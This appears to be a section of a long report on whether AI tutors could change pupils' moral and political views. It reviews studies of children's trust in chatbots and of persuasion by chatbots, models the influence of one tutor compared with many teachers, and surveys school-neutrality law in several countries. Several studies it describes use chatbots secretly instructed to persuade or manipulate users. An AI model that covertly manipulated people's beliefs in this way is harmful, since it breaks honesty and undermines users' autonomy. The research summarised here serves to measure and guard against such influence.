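In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) studied what children think makes a chatbot trustworthy. They had 115 children, aged eight to 18, build 119 chatbots, write rules for them and adjust settings for how the chatbots spoke. The settings included confidence, which ranged from "I'm not sure, but..." to flat assertion, and transparency, or how openly the chatbot explained its limits.

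| School level | Chatbots | Confidence (1 to 3) | Transparency (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 44 | 2.68 | 2.18 |
| Middle | 58 | 2.62 | 2.28 |
| High | 17 | 2.29 | 2.59 |

Younger pupils wanted their chatbots to sound sure, and no elementary pupil chose the lowest confidence setting. High-school pupils cared more that a chatbot admitted its limits. The three groups took part in different programmes (a summer school, a camp and an online course), so age may not fully explain the difference. But if younger children take certainty as a sign of trustworthiness, the confident, authoritative tone that Common Sense Media criticised in Gemini K–12 would most persuade the pupils least able to question it.

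Some of the children also judged trustworthiness by something other than accuracy. Middle-school pupils built 34 chatbots for hobbies and fun, and designed ten of them to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil who had built two called both trustworthy, including the one designed to be wrong, because "they both do what they're meant to do pretty well". An elementary teacher remembered a pupil who could not trust a chatbot character from a class story because the character had eaten an entire picnic. The first pupil was judging reliability and the second was judging character. Researchers who ask children whether they "trust AI" may therefore be combining answers to several different questions.

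The picnic is only an anecdote, but it is consistent with the research on moral advisers. Young children may decide whether to trust a machine partly by whether it behaves well. If so, they would trust a polite, helpful tutor more, whether or not its facts were correct.

### What carries over to a typed tutor

Of these findings, the importance of a track record probably applies best to AI tutors. Children responded to a track record with a humanoid robot, a truck-shaped robot and a computer, and some of the pupils who used the dinosaur chatbot looked for one. The main doubt is about age, because the selective-trust experiments mostly involved children of three to seven, while the tutors with measured use mostly teach pupils of 11 or older. Many of the first-graders in the chatbot study needed help typing their questions. Ozturk and colleagues cite a review suggesting that older children are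 less impressed by human-like features but more likely to trust the information machines give them, so the effect may well persist in older pupils.

Findings about pressure from a group of robots do not apply directly to a typed tutor, which is one voice without a body. The nearest equivalent might be a pupil who checks her tutor's answer against two other chatbots. If all three lean the same way, as models from different companies often do, she will see three sources agree and may feel surer than she should. The Plymouth researchers did not test this. Unlike a child facing a group of robots, she could also disagree without being watched by them.

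The geometry debate is harder to apply to AI tutors. González-Oliveras and colleagues tried to make the robot persuade by argument alone, with a neutral voice and restrained facial expressions, and a text-based tutor could easily make the same arguments. But they scripted the robot to keep defending its answer, whereas language models often back down when a user disagrees. Many tutors would have abandoned the claim about angle Y as soon as the pupil objected. Such tutors would rarely win a debate with a pupil, though giving in too easily creates other problems.

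However, these experiments may underestimate a tutor's influence, because nearly all of them present the child with an open disagreement. The woman and the robot give different names, or the robot contradicts the pupil's answer, and the child knows she has to choose. A pupil given a slanted lesson has only one source and no sign of disagreement, so the scepticism these children showed can help her only if something prompts her to look for another account.

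Tutors could supply that prompt themselves. Ozturk and colleagues cite one study in which learners adopted a chatbot's wrong answers less often when it expressed uncertainty, and another in which children's trust changed most when they learned where a conversational agent got its information. Both findings concern facts, but a history tutor could apply them by saying whose account it is giving and who would tell the story differently. Vendors who want their tutors to sound authoritative may be reluctant to do this.

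## Whether conversations with AI change values and for how long

In experiments, adults who discussed a moral or political question with a chatbot told to take one side usually moved towards that side, and part of the change sometimes lasted for weeks. Chatbots without such instructions had much smaller effects, or none that researchers could detect. Vendors don't normally tell AI tutors to persuade, so the largest effects probably overstate how much a tutor would change a pupil's values. None of the experiments involved schoolchildren, and most follow-ups stopped within a month.

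### Dilemmas discussed with a one-sided chatbot

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, holding that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The other was utilitarian and argued for the act with the best overall outcome. First, 124 adults with an average age of 32 judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the 20 dilemmas alone again.

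In each dilemma, participants judge whether a harmful act is appropriate. Someone who accepts the harm may care a lot about outcomes or may not mind harm very much, so the researchers used a method that Conway and Gawronski published in 2013 to separate the two. In ten of the dilemmas, the act does more good than harm, so following moral rules conflicts with getting the best outcome. In the other ten, the act does too little good to justify the harm, so it is wrong by both standards.

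The method assumes that a person answers by outcomes with probability *U*. When she doesn't, she rejects the harm on principle with probability *D*. In the conflict dilemmas she therefore rejects the harm with probability (1 − *U*)*D*, and in the others with probability *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*. Subtracting one from the other gives both scores:

$$U = R_{\text{agree}} - R_{\text{conflict}}, \qquad D = \frac{R_{\text{conflict}}}{1 - U}$$

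where *R* is the share of dilemmas of each type in which she rejected the harm. Suppose she rejects it in nine of the ten dilemmas where the principles agree and five of the ten where they conflict. Her outcome score *U* is 0.4 and her rule score *D* is about 0.83. If she later rejects only three of the conflict dilemmas, *U* rises to 0.6 while *D* slips to 0.75. (Someone who always answers by outcomes has a *U* of 1, which makes the second formula divide by zero, so Lyu and colleagues had to leave out one such participant.)

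The averages below are standardised, so that 0 is the average over both groups and all three rounds.

| Score and group | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule score, rule-based chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule score, utilitarian chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome score, rule-based chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome score, utilitarian chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

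Each chatbot raised participants' scores for its own principle and barely changed their scores for the other. Immediately after the discussions, the groups differed by d = 0.90 on the rule score and d = 0.98 on the outcome score, both large effects. A difference of 0.90 means the average person in the rule-based group scored higher than about 82% of the other group.

Two weeks later, the differences between the groups were 0.53 on rules and 0.73 on outcomes, about 40% and 25% smaller than at first. Lyu and colleagues' description of this as "only slight decay" is generous, but much of the effect remained.

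It is less clear whether participants had adopted the principle behind their verdicts or only remembered the verdicts two weeks later, since each had exchanged about 49 messages with a chatbot about these particular dilemmas. Using new dilemmas in the last round would have tested this. The experiment also had no group that discussed the dilemmas with a balanced chatbot, and 34 of the 160 people recruited did not finish.

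A second experiment tested whether the change spread to subjects the chatbots had not discussed. 274 American adults judged the dilemmas with one of the two chatbots or with none. They then rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, the death penalty, torture in the interrogation of terrorists and a ban on private gun ownership, on seven-point scales. Compared with using no chatbot, using the rule-based chatbot raised rule scores (d = 0.77) and lowered outcome scores (d = −0.75), and using the utilitarian chatbot raised outcome scores (d = 0.67).

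Lyu and colleagues estimated how much of this carried through to people's views on the policies. People with higher rule scores were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies and agreed less with ten of them. The estimated effect on agreement was largest for abortion rights, at about half a point. Higher outcome scores made no consistent difference. The pattern is neither left-wing nor right-wing. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules prefer not to change the law because they worry more about doing wrong than about failing to do good.

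These estimates are *indirect* effects, meaning the part of the difference in policy ratings that the analysis attributes to the change in rule scores, not the overall difference in support between the groups. The researchers could randomise only the chatbots, not the scores, so people with high rule scores may have disliked the policies for other reasons. If the change in rule scores did affect policy ratings, the result would be important for schools, because an ethics tutor could affect what pupils think about euthanasia without ever mentioning it.

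### Five-minute conversations in Hong Kong

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used much shorter conversations. The researchers recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, and asked them to rate how immoral various events were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one event, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler because the student fell asleep in class.

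Participants discussed four of the events with a chatbot for five minutes each. If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot had secret instructions to lower it by bringing up points such as the person's motives and the pressure they were under. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot was to raise it by mentioning things like foreseeable harm. For comparison, participants chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs after rating four other events.

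Low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and to 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8.

Some of this change could have happened without persuasion. People rarely give the same rating twice, and someone who happened to give an 8 to an event she would usually rate 7 will probably give a lower rating next time. This effect, called regression to the mean, lowers high ratings and raises low ones, which is also what the chatbot was meant to do.

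Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the comparison events into those with high initial ratings and those with low ones. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings of the discussed events did, so the immediate effect looks genuine.

The check is less convincing over two weeks. High ratings of the comparison events fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. This implies that the gap between them narrowed, although Teng and colleagues take the result as evidence that the persuasion lasted. For low ratings, the two sets did not differ significantly in how they changed. The published check compares the first rating with the second and the second with the third, but comparing the first with the third would have shown more directly whether the persuasion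 lasted.

According to the abstract, the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not significant. The conversations had no consistent effect on participants' views about how much punishment people deserve. The experiment is good evidence that a short conversation can change a moral judgement, but weak evidence about how long the change lasts.

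### Eight weeks of covert argument

Covert persuasion had very little effect outside the laboratory. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was doing so. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

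Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Part of the explanation may be that people rarely heard the argument. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses political scientist John Zaller's division of persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Lyu and colleagues ensured that participants received the message by making them discuss all 20 dilemmas. The covert chatbot could make its argument only after a user mentioned the policy, and even then it had to fit the argument into whatever the user wanted. The experiment changed both how much the chatbot argued and how openly it did so, so it can't show which mattered more.

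The subject was also different. The chatbot argued against participants' existing opinions on the economic policy, whereas few people have a settled opinion on an invented moral dilemma.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared openly persuasive chatbots with human experts, including professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The chatbots were reliably more persuasive, which the researchers attribute to the amount of information a chatbot can produce quickly. After coaching, the experts could match a chatbot limited to human writing speed and message length. An AI tutor would lose some of the chatbots' advantage because its messages are short. Persuasiveness also varies by model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven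 models in experiments with 19,145 participants and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. But a civics teacher can require the whole class to debate the minimum wage with an AI tutor, so that every pupil receives the tutor's argument. The eight-week result is therefore reassuring about mathematics tutors and chatbots that pupils use as they like, but less reassuring about a tutor that teaches politics in scheduled lessons.

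### Chatbots that nobody told to persuade

Such a tutor might still have no effect if nobody instructs it to take a side. Aldahoul and colleagues had voters discuss a policy with a model, and on average the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. This shift came entirely from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Those instructions shifted opinion by more than 10 percentage points compared with conversations that had none. Without them, the researchers detected no effect and could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter.

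This is the best evidence against the fifth link, because it tests the models' ordinary behaviour. It seems to conflict with the history experiment, in which GPT-4o's default summaries made readers slightly more liberal. The most likely explanation is that the historical events were unfamiliar to readers, while voters have heard arguments about gun control for years.

In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had about 300 American Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure political topics with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told it to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants tended to move toward the chatbot's bias, even when it went against their own party. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot also moved supporters of both parties in a liberal direction, which the researchers had not expected.

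The same participants then imagined being a mayor with spare money to divide between four services. After feedback from the conservative chatbot, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. With the liberal chatbot, Republicans raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion in this task, compared with 6% on the obscure topics. Most participants there started with a plain question, such as what the topic was, as a pupil probably would.

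*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested answers about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. Slanted answers had a strong effect on people's attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller one. Both effects were weaker for people who had come across this voting method before.

### How long a change lasts

Part of the effect of a persuasive conversation with AI seems to last at least a month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that people who discussed British politics with GPT-4o, which had been instructed to persuade them, kept between 36% and 42% of their immediate change in opinion a month later. Changes in factual belief may last longer. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy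 theory, and that the reduction had not faded two months later.

Teng and colleagues suggest that influence from AI may outlast influence from people, and cite an earlier experiment in which conformity faded within about three days. The comparison is unfair because participants in that experiment saw other people's ratings of faces, but nobody gave them a reason to change their minds. Five minutes of argument from a person might have just as lasting an effect as five minutes from a chatbot.

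*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that people became less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days after talking to a chatbot that tried to weaken their views, while conversations meant to strengthen their views had no detectable effect. An AI tutor might therefore weaken a conviction that a pupil brought from home more easily than it could strengthen one. The sycophancy experiments suggest the opposite, since agreement made people surer of themselves, but they were about personal quarrels rather than politics.

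Two weeks or a month is a short time in a child's education. If the gap between the two groups' rule scores in the dilemma experiment kept shrinking at the same rate, it would fall from 0.90 to about 0.06 in ten weeks, less than a school term. If the decline slowed, much of the gap could last for years. One follow-up isn't enough to tell which would happen.

A tutor also comes back, which the experimenters' chatbots mostly did not. Suppose each conversation moves a pupil's opinion by an amount *e*, and she keeps a share *r* of any earlier change by the time of the next one. Over many conversations the total approaches

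$$e + re + r^2e + \dots = \frac{e}{1-r}$$

If a student talks to the tutor every two weeks and keeps 59% of the effect between conversations, as the rule scores suggest, the total effect levels off at about 2.4 times that of one conversation. Under these assumptions, repeated conversations would maintain the change in her opinion but would not increase it every year. The change would start to fade when she stopped using the tutor. In reality, people may get used to an argument, or they may start to repeat it themselves and come to see it as their own.

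### Warnings and deference

A specific warning reduces persuasion but doesn't prevent it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 American adults talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes means one fewer for a citizen. ChatGPT had instructions to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold.

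Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their party. The strongest warning also described the political donations of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from the other party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Participants who read the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more.

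Another group read only that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts and that people should not treat them as the last word on contested issues. This warning had no detectable effect, yet it is the kind a school is most likely to give. The warnings that worked relied on party loyalty, which few 12-year-olds have and no school should encourage. They also made people less willing to give up a mistaken belief. The result might differ for questions of values, where there is no consensus among economists to defend.

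A warning during the conversation may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a chatbot tried to manipulate people into a negative belief, and an interface pointed out its tactics as it used them. People who saw these disclosures moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who did not. This approach needs a tactic to point out, and a tutor that simply mentions fairness before readiness isn't using one.

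People who notice that a chatbot is biased may still be influenced by it. In experiments by Fisher and colleagues, about two-thirds of the participants who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and it influenced them about as much as it influenced the rest. People who said they knew more than average about AI were somewhat less affected on some questions. The groups were small, so a modest benefit from noticing the bias could have gone undetected.

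One reason may be that people don't weigh an AI's moral advice very carefully. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people advice on everyday moral dilemmas in three studies. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but AI advice persuaded them just as much. When they talked to a real language model, neither its past performance nor their trust in it affected how much it persuaded them. In the last study, the model gave good reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive.

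Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply separately and accept it if it seems good enough. Children in the selective-trust experiments did pay attention to a machine's track record, but those experiments tested questions of fact. If pupils treat moral advice as the adults in Landes and colleagues' study did, they would accept a tutor's advice as long as it did not sound absurd, even if the tutor had not first earned their trust in mathematics.

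*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with what they believed was either an AI or another person. A language model wrote the replies in both cases. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in the pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

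Pupils ought to know that their tutor is software, but knowing could make them less inclined to argue with it. A teacher could counteract that effect by making disagreement part of the task, for example by asking each pupil to find the weakest point in what the tutor wrote.

### What carries over to pupils

Political views are most changeable in late adolescence and early adulthood. *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1989) used surveys that questioned the same American adults repeatedly over several years. The youngest group, aged 18 to 25, changed their attitudes most, and susceptibility dropped sharply after that age and stayed low. *The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting* (Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach, 2023) fitted a statistical model to decades of polls and found that political events have the largest lasting effect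 on people's party preferences between the ages of about 14 and 24, with a peak around 18.

This evidence suggests that secondary pupils would be easier to influence politically than most of the adults in the chatbot experiments, although the Hong Kong participants, who were 23 on average, were still within the most changeable years. The evidence is less clear for younger children. They have few opinions about parties, but they are learning what is fair and whom to admire, and neither study measured that.

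The openness that lets a tutor change a student's values also makes the change less likely to last. A 13-year-old persuaded by a tutor is just as open to persuasion by her friends, her parents and next year's history teacher, and she still has to live through the years in which people change their minds most. Adults are harder to persuade, but their new views may last longer.

The closest comparison from schools suggests that some changes last. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new upper secondary politics curriculum, with new textbooks, at different times in different provinces. Government documents set out the attitudes it was meant to encourage. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students, some of whom had used the old textbooks and some the new.

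To separate the effect of the books from differences between provinces and between years, the researchers measured how much views changed from one year's intake to the next in a province that had just switched, and compared this with the change over the same years in provinces that had not. Any extra change in the province that switched is probably due to the new curriculum.

Students who had used the new books had a more favourable view of how China is governed and trusted officials more. They were more likely to see China as democratic, and they were more sceptical of free markets. These were largely the changes the government had wanted, and they were still visible after the students had left school. The evidence on whether the books changed behaviour was mixed.

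A national textbook, like a national AI tutor, gives every pupil the same source. But the Chinese government chose its message deliberately, and pupils studied the books for years in a compulsory subject, so the reform is more like the chatbots instructed to persuade than an ordinary tutor. Peking University also admits some of the country's most successful pupils, who had presumably learned their textbooks unusually well. The study shows that what a school teaches can change political attitudes for years, but not that an unintended slant in a tutor would do the same. The result is still a reason for concern where a government writes the tutor's system prompt.

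No published study appears to have followed pupils who use AI tutors and measured their moral or political views over a school year or longer. The Tennessee trial ran for two years, but it measured mathematics. Adding a short survey of civic attitudes to such a trial would be fairly cheap.

The trial would need about 800 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, like that of the default history summaries. For an effect of 0.034, as in the eight-week experiment, it would need about 13,600 in each group. Both numbers would be higher if researchers assigned whole classes to a tutor instead of individual pupils. A trial the size of Eedi's, with 165 pupils, would almost certainly fail to detect such an effect.

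### One tutor in place of many teachers

The case for worrying about small effects depends on many pupils sharing one source. Suppose a pupil has *N* teachers, each with a lean on some question. The leans vary around zero with variance σ², and the pupil moves by their average. If the teachers' leans are independent, the variance of that average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

With 25 teachers and a typical lean (σ) of 0.3 points on a five-point scale, the typical net push is 0.3/√25, or 0.06 points. If one model did all the teaching, nothing would cancel its lean, and the typical push would be 0.3 points, five times as large.

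The difference in influence between teachers and a single AI model is greater across a whole country, because the model would push every pupil the same way. Pupils have different teachers, so a push to the left in one school roughly offsets a push to the right in another, and the national average hardly moves.

An obvious objection is that teachers' leans are not independent. Teachers in a country attend similar colleges, use the same textbooks and often live in the same places as one another. If the correlation between any two teachers' leans is ρ, the variance of the average becomes

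$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

With an illustrative correlation of ρ = 0.2 between teachers, the typical push from 25 teachers rises from 0.06 to 0.14. The single model's push is then about twice as large as theirs, instead of five times. Adding more teachers barely reduces their typical push, since it can't fall below σ√ρ, or 0.13 here.

A lean shared by the whole profession doesn't cancel out across teachers. If teachers in general lean left, replacing some of their teaching with a model that leans equally far left changes nothing, while a model that leans right would bring pupils closer to the middle. The useful measure for a school is therefore the difference between the model's lean and that of its own teachers, which testing the model alone can't measure.

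No school has handed all its teaching to one model, and low use greatly reduces the effect. If the tutor supplies a share *w* of the influence on a pupil and her teachers supply the rest, the tutor's push is *w* times its lean. If influence is proportional to time, a pupil who spends three hours a year with the tutor out of about 1,000 hours of lessons has a *w* of 0.003, and a lean of 0.3 moves her by 0.0009 points. The tutor's typical push matches that of 25 independent teachers only when *w* reaches 1/(1 + √25), or about 17%. If the teachers' leans have a correlation of 0.2, *w* must reach about a third.

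Time may be a poor measure of influence, because the subject of a conversation also matters. Another way to estimate the average effect is to multiply the share of pupils who discuss an unfamiliar contested subject with the tutor by the size of the effect on them. If one pupil in ten does so and shifts by 0.10 points, the effect the history summaries had on adults, the year group's average shifts by 0.01 points. Making the conversation compulsory would raise that to 0.10 points.

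## What the law requires of schools on political and moral questions

A school could break the law by using an AI tutor even if the tutor never changed a pupil's mind. English law regulates what schools promote and whether they offer pupils opposing views, and American courts can act before a lesson has taken place. A tutor can also change pupils' values lawfully, for example by making them more tolerant, which English schools have a legal duty to do. The sixth link, that the effect breaches a norm schools should keep, therefore needs its own evidence.

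The "neutrality" often expected of schools covers at least five duties: not to promote partisan views, to present opposing views fairly, not to indoctrinate, to respect parents' convictions, and not to make pupils declare a belief. Lawmakers and judges had teachers and books in mind when they wrote these rules. No court or regulator appears to have applied any of them to an AI tutor yet, so for now we can only argue by analogy about what they require of one.

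### Promotion and balance in England

Two sections of the *Education Act 1996* govern how English state schools handle politics. Section 406 requires local authorities, governing bodies and head teachers to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in the teaching of any subject. Section 407 requires them to take "such steps as are reasonably practicable" to give pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views whenever political issues come up. Unlike this duty of balance, which requires only reasonable effort, the ban is absolute. Independent schools and academies have equivalent duties under other rules.

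Neither section defines "partisan". The Department for Education's *Political impartiality in schools* (2022) takes its definition from *Dimmock*, a 2007 case in which a school governor challenged the government's plan to send Al Gore's film about climate change to secondary schools. The judge took "partisan" to mean one-sided, and balance to mean a fair and dispassionate approach. He let schools show the film as long as teachers received notes on where it was one-sided.

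According to the guidance, a teacher promotes a view by encouraging pupils to support it or, more subtly, by presenting it as undisputed fact. Opposing views don't need equal time, but pupils should hear at least two that differ significantly where practical. Schools don't have to provide balance on established facts, so a teacher can present the science of climate change without covering claims that humans aren't causing it, but should be balanced about what to do in response. Schools have to take a side on some values, because they also have a duty to promote democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty, and respect for people of other faiths and beliefs.

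Suppose the pupil writing about the voting age is at an English school and gets the reply that starts from fairness. That reply probably breaks neither rule, because it mentions the other side, and starting with fairness isn't the same as urging her to support votes at 16. If nearly every pupil gets that reply, and no lesson makes up for it, a parent would have a better case that the school is promoting that view. Lack of intent may not help the school, since the department also warns about inadvertently promoting views to pupils who are too young to tell a contested view from a fact.

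### The Beutelsbach Consensus

Germany's best-known standard comes from a 1976 meeting in the town of Beutelsbach between left-wing and conservative specialists in political education, who had been fighting bitterly over how to teach it. Hans-Georg Wehling, who took the minutes, recorded three principles on which they seemed to agree, but put a question mark in the title of his account because he wasn't sure they did. Teachers across Germany now accept the principles. The Studienseminar Bad Vilbel, a teacher-training centre in Hesse, describes them as guidance for every teacher, whatever the subject.

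The first principle forbids teachers to overwhelm pupils with opinions the teacher finds desirable and so prevent them from judging for themselves. The second, which Bruen and Grammes quote in *Controversial Issues in the Political Classroom*, is that whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics must also appear controversial in class. The last, as Wehling (1977) put it in *Konsens à la Beutelsbach*, is that pupils must be able to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways of influencing it in line with those interests.

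Under these principles, a German teacher could object to the question that ends the voting-age reply, even if every fact in the reply were fair. The English rules hardly address this kind of question. The tutor asks the pupil how she would answer the people who worry about teenagers' maturity, which assumes she disagrees with them, though she hasn't said which side she is on.

The German standard is also harder to meet by avoiding political topics. A tutor that refuses to discuss elections or political protest, as Gemini did when asked for lesson plans, easily complies with England's ban because it promotes nothing. But it hides the controversy from the pupil and doesn't teach her how she might get the voting age changed.

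### Parents' convictions and children's rights

Article 2 of Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds most European states, requires the state to respect parents' right to have their children educated in line with the parents' "religious and philosophical convictions". The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 2 of Protocol No. 1* (2025) explains that a conviction must be serious, coherent and important, which makes it more than an opinion. British parents' objection to corporal punishment met this standard, but few parents' views on the voting age would.

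In *Kjeldsen* (1976), Danish parents unsuccessfully challenged compulsory sex education in state schools. The Court held that a state may include information with religious or philosophical content in the curriculum, but may not aim to indoctrinate. Liberty's *Article 2 of the first protocol* summarises the rule as requiring schools to convey the material in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner".

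The word "aim" matters for AI tutors because their bias may be unintended. A ministry that writes a system prompt praising the government has an aim, but if a model leans to one side because of its training and nobody at the ministry has noticed, it is hard to say who was trying to indoctrinate anyone. Parents might then do better to argue that the teaching wasn't objective or pluralistic, since that standard concerns how a school teaches, not why.

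Mawhinney (2025), in *Compulsory curricula and human rights*, questions how well that test fits the article's core purpose, which she takes to be preventing the state from monopolising education. She writes about compulsory courses on subjects like sexuality and religion, but a government that put one AI model into every school would raise the same concern.

In *Lautsi* (2011), the Court allowed Italy to keep crucifixes on classroom walls, reasoning that a crucifix is a passive symbol, without the influence on pupils of didactic speech or religious activities. This reasoning is little help to schools that use AI tutors, because a tutor's speech is clearly didactic. It explains things, asks questions and corrects answers.

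These rights all belong to parents, but the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives rights to children, including freedom of thought and a say in matters that affect them. Parents may guide their child, but in a way that fits her growing capacities, so a 16-year-old who wants to hear arguments her parents reject has a stronger claim than a seven-year-old. The convention also includes values among the aims of education, such as respect for human rights, for the child's parents and for the values of her country. The United States has not ratified the convention.

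### Compelled belief and opt-outs in the United States

During the Second World War, West Virginia made pupils salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. It expelled children of Jehovah's Witnesses who refused because they regarded the salute as worshipping an image, and threatened to send them to reformatories. The US Supreme Court struck the rule down in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943). Under the ruling, schools could teach history and civics in ways that inspire patriotism and tell pupils what the salute meant, but could not make them declare a belief. The decision protected any pupil who objected, whether or not their reasons were religious.

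A tutor would rarely break this rule, but it could do so by accident. Many tutors hold back the next exercise until the pupil types the right answer, which is normal with fractions. If a civics tutor did this with "Should the voting age be 16?", the pupil would have to profess an opinion to continue her schoolwork.

*Barnette* calls political neutrality an "ideal" of public education, but the Constitution imposes no general duty of balance like the one in section 407. Some states have passed their own restrictions. A 2021 Texas law requires teachers who discuss a widely debated current issue to do so objectively and without political bias. Since 2023, Florida has banned most classroom instruction on sexual orientation and gender identity through eighth grade. The same reply from an AI tutor could therefore be lawful in one state and unlawful in another.

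The most important recent case is the US Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). In 2022 the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, introduced five storybooks with gay and transgender characters for children from kindergarten to fifth grade. It first let parents withdraw their children from these lessons but stopped within a year, partly because too many had asked. Parents of several faiths sued. Six of the nine justices sided with them and ordered that, while the case continued, the board tell them before using the books and excuse their children.

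The test was whether the teaching posed "a very real threat of undermining" the religious beliefs that parents wanted to pass on. A court must consider the children's age and whether the school presents the material neutrally or pressures pupils to conform. Before the decision, according to Brookings' *Legal experts weigh in on the implications of the 2025 Supreme Court term*, federal courts had often rejected such claims because parents could still teach their own view at home. Verfassungsblog's *Silencing Children's Rights* (2025) objects that the decision expanded parents' rights with no concern for the children's own.

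The Court did not know how any teacher had used the books, and decided that it didn't need to know. The board had given teachers suggested answers to pupils' questions. If a child said that someone born a girl can't be a boy, for example, the teacher could call the comment hurtful. The Court asked only whether teachers would burden the parents' religion if they followed these instructions.

A system prompt is a very similar document. The Eedi template contained sample replies to pupils. If the prompt for a public school's tutor included a line on how to answer questions about marriage, parents could use that line as evidence without reading any conversations. Without it, they would have to show how the model tends to answer, which is much harder. The decision may therefore give schools a reason to write fewer instructions on sensitive subjects, which would leave more of the answers to the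 model's own dispositions.

The table applies the three systems to an AI tutor in a state school. Its entries are interpretations of the law, and a court could disagree with any of them.

| What the tutor does | English impartiality duties | European Convention | US Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts nearly every voting-age essay from fairness, but mentions the other side | Arguable breach, if nothing else in the course corrects it | Unlikely breach, since a view on the voting age is rarely a conviction | No breach |
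| Celebrates same-sex marriage with seven-year-olds and corrects those who object | Unlikely breach | Depends on how objective and pluralistic the teaching is | Probable breach, if religious parents get no notice or opt-out |
| Withholds the next task until the pupil types that 16-year-olds should vote | Breach | Possible breach | Probable breach |

### Schools that must promote an official view

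Not every country expects schools to be politically neutral. China's Patriotic Education Law, in force since January 2024, requires schools to build patriotic education into their teaching, including the history of the Communist Party and the political thought of Xi Jinping. The politics textbooks that changed the views of Peking University students were part of the same policy of shaping attitudes. An AI tutor in China that presented one-party rule as an open question would not fulfil this duty. China's rules for generative AI also require such services to uphold "core socialist values".

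In July 2025 the European Court held Russia responsible for widespread abuses in occupied parts of Ukraine, including the "indoctrination of Ukrainian schoolchildren" (quoted in Global Rights Compliance, *ECtHR Issues its Judgment in the Inter-State Case*, 2025). Ukrinform's *Unprecedented ECHR ruling* lists the right to education among those that Russia violated. The Court also counted parents' views on the history and status of Ukraine as convictions. This goes beyond religion and suggests that the law can protect a family's account of its own country's past.

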